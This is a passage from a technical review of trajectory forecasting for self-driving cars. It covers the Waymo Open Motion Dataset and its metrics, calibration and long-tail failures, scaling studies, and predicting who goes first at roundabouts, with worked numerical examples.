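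where **r** is the other road user's position relative to the car and **u** is their relative velocity. Suppose a cyclist is 10 metres ahead and 5 metres to the right, riding left across the road at 4 metres per second, while the car drives forward at 8. Then **r** is (10, 5), **u** is (−8, −4) and *t* is 100 / 80 = 1.25 seconds, at which point the distance between them is zero. An ordinary time-to-collision figure for two vehicles in the same lane would miss this crossing movement. Wang, Kou and colleagues used a cutoff of 1.53 seconds for their own version of the measure and extracted 4,002 interactions.

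Researchers could use such recordings to work out what a car in the scene could not have seen, and test whether its software slowed down for the hidden areas that mattered. The drone is too high to record faces, though, so the dataset can't show whether a rider looked at the car before pulling out.

The evidence is thinnest for body cues. *BikeActions* has 852 labelled samples, of which 62 show a left hand signal and 67 a right one. Its test set is 15% of the samples, so it should contain only about 19 signals, and one more mistake would change a model's accuracy on them by about 5 percentage points. All the recordings come from one city in dry daylight. More importantly, the task is to recognise what someone is doing now, so a model could recognise every raised arm and still be unable to predict whether or when the cyclist will turn.

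To measure how much body cues help, researchers would have to forecast the same riders' paths with and without posture information, using the same model and training data. Varying the number of training clips would show whether the cues still help when ordinary movement data is plentiful. Buettner and colleagues' recordings and labels could be a start, but 129 hand signals are too few to settle the question.

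## The Waymo Open Motion Dataset: how predictions are trained and scored

To compare forecasting models, researchers need to test them on the same traffic. Many use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a collection of street scenes that Waymo presented in 2021. A model is given one second of movement and forecasts the next eight seconds.

### How Waymo chose the scenes

In most recorded driving, vehicles go straight at a steady speed, which teaches a model little about merges or turns. To find more useful examples, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues wrote database queries for simple events, such as a vehicle changing lanes or two road users crossing paths within a certain time of each other (*Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, 2021). They combined these queries to search a far larger store of Waymo's driving for merges, lane changes, unprotected turns, and encounters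 between vehicles and pedestrians or cyclists. They also looked for pairs of road users that came very close together or accelerated hard.

The search produced about 104,000 scenes from six US cities, totaling 574 hours. Each scene is 20 seconds long, with ten measurements a second. At least one pedestrian appears in 57% of the scenes, but only 16% include a cyclist.

This kind of search mostly finds situations that someone thought to describe. A query for merges would not find the pickup in Phoenix that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, unless it happened to be near a merge.

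The dataset's labels are also better than those a car produces while driving. A car's software has to locate everything immediately. Ettinger and colleagues used slower software that processed each recording afterwards, so it could use later frames to correct earlier ones. In a check on five recordings, the boxes it drew around objects were about as accurate as those drawn by people. Researchers can therefore study forecasting without the noise from perception, but their models get cleaner input than they would in traffic. A score on this dataset can't reveal a failure like the one in Tempe, where the software kept changing its classification of Elaine Herzberg.

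### Single road users and pairs

For testing, scenes are divided into 9.1-second windows, each with ten past measurements, one present measurement and 80 future ones. The model also receives a map and the state of the traffic lights. The one second of history is enough to estimate a car's speed but not to see a driver hesitate for three seconds at the mouth of a side street. Other datasets provide more history. Argoverse 2, for example, has 250,000 scenarios with five seconds of history and six seconds to forecast, according to *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles*.

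In the standard task, a model forecasts the motion of up to eight road users in a scene. Each road user's forecast is scored separately, so the task tests marginal prediction. When selecting these road users, Waymo favoured ones that don't continue straight at the same speed. The model can give six trajectories for each road user, with a confidence score for each trajectory.

The interactive task covers only the two road users whose encounter the search found. A model must output six joint forecasts, each with a trajectory for both road users and a single weight, according to *MotionLM* (2023), which presented a forecasting model tested on both tasks. Of these pairs, 77.5% are two vehicles, 14.9% are a vehicle and a pedestrian, and 7.6% are a vehicle and a cyclist.

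Ettinger and colleagues tested whether the road users in each pair influence each other. They trained a model to forecast one road user's motion both with and without knowledge of what the other would actually do. They measured the difference between the two forecasts using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. It was above 10 for 73% of pairs in the interactive set and 48% in the standard set.

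### What the scores measure

The most common score is minADE, the average distance between the true trajectory and the closest of the model's guesses:

minADE = minₖ (1/*T*) Σₜ |*s*ₜ − *ŝ*ₜ,ₖ|

*s*ₜ is the road user's true position at moment *t*, *ŝ*ₜ,ₖ is the position in guess number *k*, and *T* is the number of moments. For each guess, the formula averages the distance between the true and guessed positions over the trajectory, then takes the smallest average. The final displacement error is the distance at the last moment, and minFDE is the smallest such error among the guesses.

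For pairs, the formula averages the error over both road users before taking the minimum across forecasts, so to score well, a single forecast has to be accurate for both. Suppose one joint forecast is 0.3 metres off for the first car and 6 metres off for the second, and another forecast has these errors the other way round. Each car scored separately has a minADE of 0.3 metres, but the pair scored jointly has a minADE of 3.15 metres, because neither forecast describes what the two cars did together.

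The miss rate is the share of cases in which no guess comes close enough to the road user's actual position. For a road user travelling at 25 mph or more, a guess for eight seconds ahead must be within 3 metres sideways and 6 metres lengthways. The limits are tighter for slower road users, falling to half those distances at about 3 mph. Three metres is most of a lane's width, so a guess can put a fast car mostly in the wrong lane and still count as close enough.

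The overlap rate measures how often a model's highest-confidence forecast has a road user collide with another. In the interactive set, a simple learned model forecast such collisions for 36% of vehicles, even though its input included each vehicle's recent movement.

Mean average precision (mAP) takes confidence into account. All guesses in the test set are ranked from most to least confident. At each point in the ranking, precision is the share of guesses so far that matched, and recall is the share of road users with a match so far. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, so a model scores well if its matching guesses come early in the ranking. Ettinger and colleagues calculate average precision separately for eight trajectory shapes, including left turns, U-turns and staying still, and take the mean. A variant called soft mAP doesn't penalise additional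 matching guesses for the same road user.

### A cut-in that scores well

Suppose a car in the next lane suddenly cuts in front of a self-driving car at 30 mph. It has moved 1.8 metres sideways after two seconds and 3.7 metres after four, and then stays in its new lane. The model made these six guesses (all the numbers are invented):

| Guess | Probability | Average distance from the true path |
|---|---|---|
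| Stays in lane at the same speed | 0.40 | 3.2 m |
| Stays in lane, slightly faster | 0.25 | 4.0 m |
| Stays in lane, slightly slower | 0.15 | 4.0 m |
| Stays in lane and brakes | 0.10 | 7.0 m |
| Moves away to the far side | 0.08 | 9.0 m |
| Cuts in | 0.02 | 0.25 m |

To keep the arithmetic short, this example compares positions only at two, four, six and eight seconds. The top guess is wrong by 1.8, 3.7, 3.7 and 3.7 metres, an average of 3.2 metres. The cut-in guess is wrong by 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 metres, an average of 0.25 metres. So all three scores look excellent, with a minADE of 0.25 metres, a minFDE of 0.4 metres and no miss.

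With the penalties from the earlier driveway example, 100 for a collision and 10 for braking, a planner would keep its speed, because the expected penalty for doing so is 2 and the penalty for braking is 10. If the model had given the cut-in a probability of 0.40 and the top guess 0.02, the planner would have braked, but minADE would have been the same.

Weighting each guess's average distance by its probability makes the score depend on the probabilities. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure, called wADE, alongside minADE. In the example, wADE is 4.3 metres, and swapping the two probabilities lowers it to 3.2 metres. The original probabilities would also lower the mAP score, because they rank five wrong guesses above the right one.

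mAP depends only on the order of the confidence scores. If a model divided every score by ten, its mAP wouldn't change, even though a cut-in with a 20% chance would now appear to have a 2% chance. Ettinger and colleagues present mAP as a measure of calibration, which is true only in the loose sense that more confident predictions should be right more often. A planner that weighs probabilities against penalties needs those probabilities to match actual frequencies, which can't be estimated from a single cut-in.

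### Why common behaviour dominates

A model can predict the path of the cut-in accurately and still give it a tiny probability, because training treats the path and its probability separately. *TrajFlow* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical method. For each recording, training finds the predicted path closest to what happened, moves it closer still, and raises its confidence score while lowering the scores of the others. This lets some predicted paths specialise in unusual manoeuvres instead of merging with the common ones. But the cut-in path is rarely the closest, so training usually lowers its score.

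That is reasonable if nothing in the scene reveals which cars will cut in. If there is a faint cue, though, training gives the model little incentive to learn it. A standard penalty for a forecast is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to what happened. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 similar cars cut in. The model's best uninformed answer is 1% for every car, with an average penalty of

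−(0.01 × ln 0.01 + 0.99 × ln 0.99) = 0.056

Even a cue that identified all ten cars perfectly could reduce the loss by only 0.056 per case. At a junction where half the cars turn left and half turn right, a perfect cue would reduce it by 0.69 per case, about 12 times as much. Training therefore tends to improve predictions of common choices first. The model also has only ten cut-ins from which to learn the cue.

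Averages cause a similar problem in testing. Thuremella, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Ensemble of Pre-Trained Models for Long-Tailed Trajectory Prediction*, compared three well-known forecasting models. They measured the average distance between the true path and each model's single most likely guess, then looked separately at the cases with the largest errors. These are the results on nuScenes, in metres:

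| Model | All cases | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoBot | 3.23 | 9.47 | 15.49 |
| Wayformer | 2.49 | 7.80 | 13.47 |
| MTR | 2.55 | 7.67 | 13.03 |

Wayformer has a slightly lower average error than MTR but a higher error in the hardest 1% of cases. Halving its error in those cases would lower its average only from 2.49 to about 2.42 metres. A developer who cared only about the average could gain as much by cutting the error in ordinary driving by 3%.

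"Hardest" here means hardest for that model, which isn't the same as most dangerous. Rao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL*, point out that a rare movement may be easy to predict and a common one very hazardous. They define difficult cases in three ways: by prediction error, how soon a collision would occur, and how abruptly the road user changes speed or direction. A test set chosen by collision risk would be more useful for safety.

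### Results on the two tasks

Yan and colleagues reported some of the best results on the Waymo dataset as of June 2025. The table compares their model, TrajFlow, with Scene Transformer (2021) and MTR++, a later version of MTR. Distances are in metres.

| Task | Model | minADE | minFDE | Miss rate | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Scene Transformer | 0.61 | 1.21 | 15.6% | 0.28 |
| Standard | MTR++ | 0.59 | 1.19 | 13.0% | 0.43 |
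| Standard | TrajFlow | 0.57 | 1.17 | 11.6% | 0.46 |
| Interactive | Scene Transformer | 0.98 | 2.19 | 49.4% | 0.12 |
| Interactive | MTR++ | 0.88 | 1.95 | 41.4% | 0.23 |
| Interactive | TrajFlow | 0.94 | 2.15 | 41.8% | 0.25 |

On the standard task, minADE fell by only 7% between Scene Transformer and TrajFlow, while mAP rose by 65%. Scene Transformer could already produce a trajectory close to the true one, which means much of the later progress was in ranking the guesses better and missing fewer road users.

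Pairs are much harder to predict. In about 42% of them, none of TrajFlow's six joint forecasts was close enough for both road users. If each road user had an independent 11.6% chance of a miss, as in the standard task, about 22% of pairs would have at least one miss. The actual rate is nearly twice that, partly because the interactive task uses harder scenes and partly because a single forecast has to be right about both road users.

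The choice of score also changes the ranking. TrajFlow has the highest mAP of the ten models that Yan and colleagues list for the interactive task, but MTR++ has a lower minADE, minFDE and miss rate. None of these scores directly measures whether the model predicted which road user would go first.

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that confidence scores often don't reflect accuracy, and they added a training penalty for ranking the guesses in the wrong order. In a test using a fifth of the training data, the penalty raised mAP from 0.360 to 0.370. The penalty concerns the order of the guesses, so although they call the result better calibration, it doesn't show that events given a 2% chance happen 2% of the time.

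Newer models may have surpassed these results. Song and colleagues claim that UniMotion achieves state-of-the-art performance on the same dataset after being adjusted to each task.

Waymo deliberately selected difficult movements for the dataset, so a miss rate of 11.6% doesn't mean that a robotaxi misjudges 11.6% of the road users it meets. When predicting eight seconds ahead, a forecast that simply kept each vehicle's current speed and direction missed 95% of the vehicles in the standard set, which would be implausibly high for ordinary traffic.

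### Where the models fail

Models that rely heavily on the map have trouble predicting sudden turns. Thuremella and colleagues found that Wayformer and MTR usually predicted paths that followed the lanes. The predictions of AutoBot, a much smaller model, didn't always follow the lane markings. AutoBot was less accurate overall but better at sharp turns and irregular paths. The researchers suspect it is too small to interpret the map properly. The larger models may have learned to rely on lanes too much, as Uber's software did in Tempe.

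U-turns are so rare that they would barely affect an ordinary average. In mAP, left and right U-turns are two of the eight categories, so they determine a quarter of the score. This gives developers a reason to work on them, but the overall mean doesn't show whether a model is weak at U-turns or at something else.

When a driver's intention is ambiguous, a model can spread its predictions widely or concentrate them on one outcome. Wayformer spreads its predictions more widely than MTR, but the one it ranks most likely isn't always the closest to the truth, whereas MTR's top-ranked prediction is often very accurate. A wide spread improves a model's score on minADE, which Thuremella and colleagues criticise for rewarding "lucky 'shotgun' predictions". They prefer to score only the most likely prediction, because a planner can use it more easily. But that score ignores whether the model also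 predicted the other possibilities, which contingency planning depends on.

Models also do much worse at predicting vehicles without a map. Ettinger and colleagues trained a simple forecasting model with and without one. For vehicles in the standard set, adding the map lowered minADE from 2.63 to 1.54 metres and the miss rate from 67% to 32%. For pedestrians, who are less tied to lanes, minADE fell only from 0.73 to 0.66 metres. These tests don't show how well a model that depends on its map predicts in a construction site where the lanes have moved, and where an outdated map could be worse than none.

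The benchmark mostly doesn't test how models handle occlusion. The dataset marks moments when the sensors couldn't see a road user, but a model has to forecast only road users who are already visible, and the overlap rate excludes anyone who appears later. A model could therefore get a perfect score on a scene like the one in San Francisco where a cyclist came out from behind a truck.

Even after a hidden road user appears, the car has very little history of their movement. Prutsch, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *SHARP*, criticise benchmarks for giving every model a fixed-length history. In traffic, a car may have tracked one vehicle for ten seconds and another for only a few tenths of a second. Their model processes observations in short windows and carries information forward between them. They also train it on single windows so that it can forecast the movement of someone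 who has just appeared.

*DeMo++* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) also divides isolated scenes into sequences, so that the model can use its earlier forecasts when it makes a new one. This should make forecasts steadier, but a wrong forecast that persisted for too long could make planning worse.

### Would more data solve the problem?

If models fail at rare behaviour because they have seen too little of it, recording more traffic should help. The strongest evidence for this comes from Waymo, where Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, nearly 800 times as much as the public dataset contains. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Each model received five seconds of history and forecast the next 11 seconds for eight road users jointly.

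The models work rather like language models. They divide movement into small steps from a fixed list and predict a probability for each possible next step. Baniodeh and colleagues set seven budgets for the amount of computation in training. Within each budget, they varied the size of the model and the number of examples to find the best combination. As the budget grew, the training penalty at the best combination fell along a predictable curve:

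*L* = *aC*ᵇ + *L*∞

*C* is the amount of computation, *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the results, with *b* negative, and *L*∞ is the limit that *L* approaches as *C* grows. The best model size grew in proportion to *C*^0.63 and the best number of examples in proportion to *C*^0.44. Ten times as much computation is therefore best used on a model about 4.3 times as large, trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

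Forecasts improved for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Both minADE and wADE fell, so the gains weren't limited to the closest of several predictions. The larger models also failed less often in simulated driving. The best models were about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same amount of computation. Baniodeh and colleagues think this may be partly because driving models need more examples to learn uncommon behaviour.

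The amount of data could matter because larger datasets contain more examples of rare manoeuvres. If a manoeuvre happens once in 10,000 hours of driving, Waymo's 447,000 hours would contain about 45 cases, and 2.8 times as much data would contain about 125. The 5.5 hours of labelled driving in nuScenes would almost certainly contain none.

Data on other drivers also helps a model learn to drive. Baniodeh and colleagues trained some models only on the movements of surrounding road users and tested them on the self-driving car. Ten miles of these observations helped as much as two to three miles of recordings that included the car's own driving. All the data came from Waymo's cars, though, so observations from a different source might help less.

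A trained model can also cover more rare outcomes if it generates more samples. If it gives a cut-in a 2% chance, the probability that at least one of *n* samples contains a cut-in is

1 − 0.98ⁿ

If a model gives an outcome a 2% probability, the chance that at least one sample includes it is 15% with 8 samples, 73% with 64 and almost 100% with 1,024. Baniodeh and colleagues found that taking more samples improved both accuracy and coverage, until the gains levelled off and a larger model became the better use of computation. But more samples don't correct the model's 2% estimate. The samples also have to be reduced to a few representative trajectories, which may remove a rare one.

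Scaling appears to have limits. The fitted curve has a floor, which may exist because some human behaviour can't be predicted from the information provided, or may be a product of the data. Each 30-second recording yielded about nine overlapping examples, so the 541 million examples contain much less variety than the same number of separate recordings would. Baniodeh and colleagues also suspect that the limited description of each scene held the models back. If so, adding details such as a cyclist's posture might improve predictions even if more hours of the same boxes would not.

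Other studies of scale have had mixed results, according to Baniodeh and colleagues' review. Yao and colleagues (2025) found that their largest models overfitted, meaning they learned details of the training data that didn't carry over to new scenes. But Yao's team used far less computation and didn't disclose how much data they had, so their result doesn't contradict Waymo's.

Researchers studying long-tail cases instead try to learn more from existing data. Rao and colleagues created altered copies of trajectories, grouped similar cases and focused training on the difficult ones in each group. They report errors up to 28.8% lower than the best earlier methods on the hardest 1% of cases, with competitive accuracy overall. They used nuScenes and ETH/UCY, a much smaller collection that isn't focused on driving.

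Thuremella and colleagues averaged the most likely trajectories from AutoBot, Wayformer and MTR without retraining the models. They gave more weight to the more confident models and reduced the error by about 10% compared with the best single model. Only 15–18% of the cases in each model's hardest tenth were hard for all three, so one model could often compensate for another. On MTR's hardest cases, Wayformer's average error was 4.90 metres and MTR's was 7.48 metres. This comparison favours Wayformer because the researchers chose the cases in which MTR had done worst.

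Averaging can also produce a path that nobody would take, like the merged forecast in which the hatchback drives into the fence. Such a path could be fewer metres from the true one than a confident prediction of the wrong turn, and still be useless to a planner.

The two sides haven't really tested each other's claims. Waymo's study separates its results by type of road user but not by how rare or dangerous the behaviour was, so the average could improve steadily while errors about sudden cut-ins barely changed. The long-tail studies show that a better training method helps on small datasets, but not whether it would still help with 447,000 hours of driving, which would include more examples of many rare cases. Waymo could test this by running its 84 models on a fixed set of dangerous encounters, chosen without reference to any model's errors, and then retraining some of them with Rao and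 colleagues' method.

A study by Zheng and colleagues (2024), which Baniodeh and colleagues also describe, comes closest to a compromise. It used 30,000 hours of driving in 23 types of scenario. Performance improved with more data, and it also improved significantly when rare scenarios made up a larger share of the data. That suggests developers should choose additional recordings carefully instead of just collecting more. But they can select only for situations they already know to look for, and few people would have thought to look for a pickup towed backwards with its wheels turned.

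## Roundabouts: predicting who goes first

At a roundabout, a driver mostly needs to know who will go first, which the scores on the Waymo dataset don't measure directly. An entering driver usually has to give way to traffic already in the roundabout, without a traffic light to control entry. Deciding whether to take a gap in that traffic or wait for the next one is called gap acceptance.

### Why the exit matters so much

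Suppose a self-driving car is waiting to enter a roundabout while another car comes round towards it. The self-driving car can go if the other car leaves at the exit just before it, but has to wait if the other car stays on the roundabout. The other car's path looks much the same in both cases until shortly before the exit, and its driver may not indicate. *How Do Drivers Behave at Roundabouts in a Mixed Traffic?* (Abu Hamad, Hasiba and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier study of five roundabouts in which about 90% of drivers broke at least one traffic rule. The most common violations were leaving without indicating and entering without giving way.

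Schlamp, Gerner and colleagues (2026), in *ROSA*, measured how much it helps to know which exit a vehicle will take. They trained a model on drone recordings of one busy roundabout from the openDD collection to forecast everyone's position up to five seconds ahead. They then checked how well it predicted when a circulating vehicle would be in front of an entry. One second ahead, the model correctly predicted 98% of the occasions when a vehicle was there. Five seconds ahead, it predicted only 47% of them, and 44% of its predictions that a vehicle would be there were wrong.

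When the researchers also gave the model each vehicle's exit, it caught 75% at five seconds, and only 25% of its warnings were false. They took the exits from the vehicles' recorded paths, so the model had perfect information about them. A real car could get something similar only if other vehicles shared their planned routes. Knowing the exits reduced the average position error much less, from 1.29 to 1.10 metres, so position error alone would understate the value of that information.

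Five seconds is a reasonable time to look ahead. Cars in *openDD*, which Breuer, Termöhlen and colleagues (2020) recorded at seven roundabouts, averaged about 6.9 metres per second (15 mph). At that speed, a driver who needs a four-second gap to enter has to judge a car about 28 metres away. When predicting four seconds ahead, the model without exit information already missed 37% of the vehicles that would be in front of an entry.

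The curve makes simple forecasts unreliable too. If a car follows a circle of radius *r* at speed *v*, a forecast that it will continue in a straight line is wrong after *t* seconds by roughly

(*vt*)² / 2*r*

Extrapolating a vehicle's recent motion in a straight line would probably have helped with the bus in San Francisco and the pickup in Phoenix, but at a roundabout it predicts that every circulating car will leave the road on the outside. For a car travelling at 6.9 metres per second around a circle with a radius of 18 metres, the predicted position is off by 1.3 metres after one second and 5.3 metres after two.

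Local habits can also matter more than the formal rule. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) describes a seven-way roundabout so busy that a driver without right of way may wait minutes to enter while people behind honk. In one recording, a driver enters anyway and forces a car with right of way to stop. Drivers there mostly expect this and are ready to react, according to the paper. A model that had learned only the formal rule would wrongly predict that the car with right of way would go first.

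### Two drivers and four outcomes

Suppose an entering driver and a circulating driver reach the same part of a crowded roundabout together. Each goes or yields with probability 0.5, and in reality exactly one of them goes. (These numbers are invented.) Multiplying separate forecasts for the two drivers, as with the hatchback and the cyclist, gives this:

| | Circulating driver goes | Circulating driver yields |
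|---|---|---|
| Entering driver goes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Entering driver yields | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Half of the probability is on two outcomes that never happen: both drivers go and collide, or both wait.

A self-driving car waiting at the next entry has to predict how many cars are about to come past. The number is always one, but the multiplied forecast gives a 25% chance that no car comes, so the planner may prepare to use a gap that will never appear. It may also wait to avoid a crash that won't happen.

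Better separate forecasts can't solve this problem, because these are already perfect. If *c* is the probability that both drivers go, and each driver goes half the time, the table has to look like this:

| | Circulating driver goes | Circulating driver yields |
|---|---|---|
| Entering driver goes | *c* | 0.5 − *c* |
| Entering driver yields | 0.5 − *c* | *c* |

Every value of *c* from 0 to 0.5 is consistent with the two separate forecasts. Multiplying the forecasts assumes that *c* is 0.25, but the true value is 0. A joint model has to learn *c* from recordings of both drivers.

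One way to build a joint forecast is to predict the first driver, *A*, and then the second, *B*, given what the first does:

p(*A*, *B*) = p(*A*) × p(*B* | *A*)

The entering driver goes with probability 0.5. If they go, the circulating driver goes with probability 0, so the chance that both go is 0.5 × 0 = 0, and the chance that only the entering driver goes is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If the entering driver yields, the circulating driver goes with probability 1, so the chance that only the circulating driver goes is also 0.5, and the chance that both yield is 0.

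A test that scores each driver separately can't detect the improvement. With the penalty −ln *p*, each driver's forecast gets 0.69 whichever method the model uses. If the test scores the two drivers as a pair, the penalty is 0.69 for the joint forecast and 1.39 for the one that multiplies the separate probabilities. The problem grows with traffic. If three such pairs meet around the roundabout and the planner draws outcomes from the separate forecasts, only one draw in eight has exactly one driver going in every pair.

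The joint forecast still doesn't determine which driver will go first, so the planner has to wait for more evidence or, as in contingency planning, choose an initial move that is safe in either case.

### What the drone recordings contain

To learn how often drivers go or yield, a model needs many examples of nearly the same situation. A drone can record these by hovering over one roundabout for hours, while a car collecting data around a city may pass it only a few times. The three main collections of drone recordings are rounD, openDD and INTERACTION.

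| | rounD | openDD | INTERACTION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabouts | 3 | 7 | 5, plus 6 other locations |
| Hours recorded | Over 6 | 62.7 | 16.5 in total |
| Trajectories | 13,746 | 84,774 | 40,054 in total |

The rounD recordings come from in and around Aachen, Germany. Zhang (2024), in *Exploring rounD Dataset for Domain Generalization in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, notes that they all show good weather and that only about 10% start in the afternoon. Drivers varied their speed much more in the morning. The sites are also unevenly represented. When Hasan, Paschalidis and colleagues (2021) built a forecasting model for *Maneuver-based Anchor Trajectory Hypotheses at Roundabouts*, 20 of their 22 recordings came from the same roundabout.

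Drone recordings can leave out useful evidence. *Risk Assessment of Roundabout Scenarios in Virtual Testing* reports that part of the north and south entrances in rounD is missing, and describes using the lane centreline to fill in the approaching vehicles' paths. A driver either slows down or doesn't in those last metres before the entry. openDD records position, heading, size, speed, acceleration and type of road user, but not indicators, so a model can't learn from it how reliable turn signals are. The overhead view also gives models clearer data than a self-driving car would have, particularly when a truck or a planted central island blocks the car's view.

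Pedestrians and cyclists are scarce in roundabout datasets. Abu Hamad and colleagues counted 113 in rounD, against 13,507 vehicles. openDD has 3,402, or 4% of its trajectories. Many researchers remove even these. Hasan's team excluded pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and Zhang excluded buses as well, because there were too few examples and they moved differently from cars. *Cheap and Deterministic Inference for Deep State-Space Models of Interacting Dynamical Systems* (2023) removed pedestrians, bicycles and parked vehicles on the grounds that they had a negligible influence on how vehicles behaved.

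Abu Hamad's team found some evidence against that last claim. They sorted drivers into groups using 13 measures of how much each driver's speed and acceleration varied. Of the drivers who had interacted with a pedestrian or cyclist, 77% fell into the group labelled "conservative", compared with 42% of the others. That label is doubtful, because the researchers say that higher values mean more aggressive driving, but the "conservative" group had higher values than the "normal" group on 11 of the 13 measures. They also counted 3,681 drivers as interacting with just 113 people, so some of those drivers may only have passed nearby. The two sets of drivers still drove differently, although differences between the three sites could be part of the reason.

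If a driver leaving the roundabout stops for someone on a zebra crossing, the cars behind may have to stop on the roundabout itself. A prediction model that never receives the pedestrian's position has no information about why the queue formed.

Crashes are even rarer. rounD contains none, and Zhan and colleagues mention one slight collision, at an ordinary intersection. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* describes a dataset that does include crashes, from a two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor with the fourth-highest crash rate in Michigan. It contains trajectories of vehicles that crashed, recorded by roadside sensors, along with crash videos and police reports.

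### Four models on the same gaps

In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) tested how well four forecasting models handle gap acceptance. They built software that trains and tests different models under identical conditions, and extracted cases from rounD in which an entering vehicle could go ahead of a circulating one or yield to it. ADAPT, FJMP and AutoBot forecast all road users jointly, while Wayformer forecasts each one separately.

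The researchers scored the trajectories by minADE and miss rate, using six guesses. They also read off from the predicted trajectories whether the entering driver would go first, and scored that in two ways. The area under the curve (AUC) measures ranking. If we pick one gap that a driver accepted and one that a driver rejected, AUC is the chance that the model rated the accepted gap as more likely to be accepted. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The other score is the expected calibration error, for which lower is better. These are the results for models trained only on rounD:

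| Model | minADE | Joint minADE | Miss rate | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 1.36 m | 1.95 m | 26.3% | 0.974 | 0.500 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 m | 2.14 m | 44.2% | 0.986 | 0.421 |
| ADAPT | 1.74 m | 2.58 m | 50.9% | 0.990 | 0.419 |
| FJMP | 2.02 m | 2.45 m | 64.5% | 0.990 | 0.259 |

Ranking the four models by minADE gives the reverse of their order by calibration error. Wayformer has the best minADE and the worst calibration error, and FJMP has the opposite. Wayformer ranks first even on joint minADE, which is supposed to reward getting pairs right.

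Schumann and colleagues suggest that FJMP predicts interactions better because it forecasts the whole scene jointly. That fits the worked example, but it can't be the full explanation, because ADAPT and AutoBot are also joint models and are much worse calibrated than FJMP.

The AUC differences are also too small to rely on. When the researchers trained the models on a different dataset, FJMP went from joint first to last. In a separate experiment with nine splits of that dataset, FJMP's joint distance scores were better than Wayformer's on some splits and worse on others. FJMP's lead in calibration is more consistent. It had the lowest error in all three training set-ups, though in one it beat ADAPT by only 0.001.

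AUC, like mAP, depends only on the order of the forecasts, so a model can score almost perfectly and still have a calibration error of 0.5. Suppose a model gives every gap that drivers accept a 51% chance of acceptance, and every gap they reject a 49% chance. AUC is 1 because every accepted gap ranks above every rejected one, but each forecast is wrong by 49 percentage points. These forecasts would be almost useless to a planner that weighs outcomes by their probability, because the two groups' probabilities are nearly the same.

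This kind of error is fairly easy to correct, because temperature scaling with a factor below 1 moves the probabilities away from 50%. A model that ranks the gaps badly would need to learn something new. However, half of the study's 12 calibration errors are 0.499 or 0.500, which is suspicious, and the way the software turns trajectories into probabilities may be partly responsible.

The AUC scores could also be high because most of these decisions were already obvious. A driver who is braking hard towards the entry line has nearly decided to yield. To find out how early a model correctly predicts who will go first, researchers need to track its forecasts as the two vehicles approach each other.

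### How early models recognise the order

The study of mode collapse by Hugenholtz and colleagues does this, although it uses nuScenes recordings of merging and crossing vehicles, not specifically roundabouts. It adds up how far a line drawn from one vehicle to the other turns while they pass. The direction of the total turn, clockwise or anticlockwise, shows which vehicle went first.

Suppose one car drives north and another drives east across the same point, both at 5 metres per second. The northbound car starts 10 metres from the point and the eastbound car 15 metres, so the northbound car crosses first. Over four seconds, the line from the eastbound car to the northbound one turns about 150 degrees anticlockwise. Swapping the starting distances makes it turn about 150 degrees clockwise, so the direction of the turn shows which car crosses first. A forecast can get this order right even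 if its positions are several metres out, or get it wrong while staying close to both true paths.

The method would need adjusting for a roundabout. Where people drive on the right, traffic circulates anticlockwise, so the line between two cars gradually rotates anticlockwise regardless of which went first. Researchers would have to subtract that rotation or stop measuring soon after the cars meet.

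Hugenholtz's team also had to determine when either vehicle could still go first. At each moment, they simulated one vehicle speeding up and the other slowing down, then the reverse, within limits for comfortable driving. They treated the order as open if both versions avoided a collision, and as settled once only one did. They counted mode collapse whenever both orders were possible but the model's forecasts included only one.

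They compared AgentFormer, a joint model that makes five forecasts, with two simple alternatives. One assumed that every vehicle would keep its speed and heading. The other, called an oracle, knew everyone's future path but not their speed, and tried to cover every possible order. These are the results for forecasts six seconds ahead:

| | AgentFormer | Constant velocity | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
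| Moments when the top forecast had the right order | 74.0% | 80.6% | 86.0% |
| Moments when any forecast had the right order | 89.3% | 80.6% | 100% |
| Moments with mode collapse | 69.8% | 100% | 18.6% |
| Pairs with the right order from the start | 56.1% | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Pairs with the wrong order until the end | 9.8% | 2.4% | 0% |

The last two rows refer to the top forecast. When AgentFormer didn't have the right order from the start, its last wrong forecast came an average of 1.9 seconds before the order was settled. At 15 mph, a car covers about 13 metres in that time, which is enough distance to stop. In 4.9% of pairs, none of its five forecasts had the right order even at the last moment.

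These percentages come from only 41 pairs of vehicles, so 9.8% is four pairs, 4.9% is two and 2.4% is one. Only six pairs had recordings that covered a full six seconds before the order was settled. The researchers couldn't get a fourth model, Categorical Traffic Transformer, to work properly, and they warn that its poor results don't represent its real performance.

The constant-velocity forecast did better than AgentFormer's top forecast because, in most pairs, the vehicles' current speeds already determined who would go first. But it includes only one outcome, so it doesn't cover the case where a driver changes their mind. Its straight-line paths would also fit a roundabout much less well than they fit the crossings and merges in nuScenes.

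AgentFormer's mode collapse rate of 70% overstates the problem, because simulating both orders shows only that they are physically possible, and a model can reasonably omit a very unlikely one. The wrong forecasts just before the order was settled are more worrying. We'd need to connect the models to a planner to find out whether these forecasts would cause a crash, especially since a car can brake harder than the comfortable limits used in the simulations.

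Distance scores ranked the models differently here too. AgentFormer had the lowest joint minADE, at 2.86 metres against 3.56 for the oracle, although the oracle always included the right order and AgentFormer didn't.

### New roundabouts and other countries

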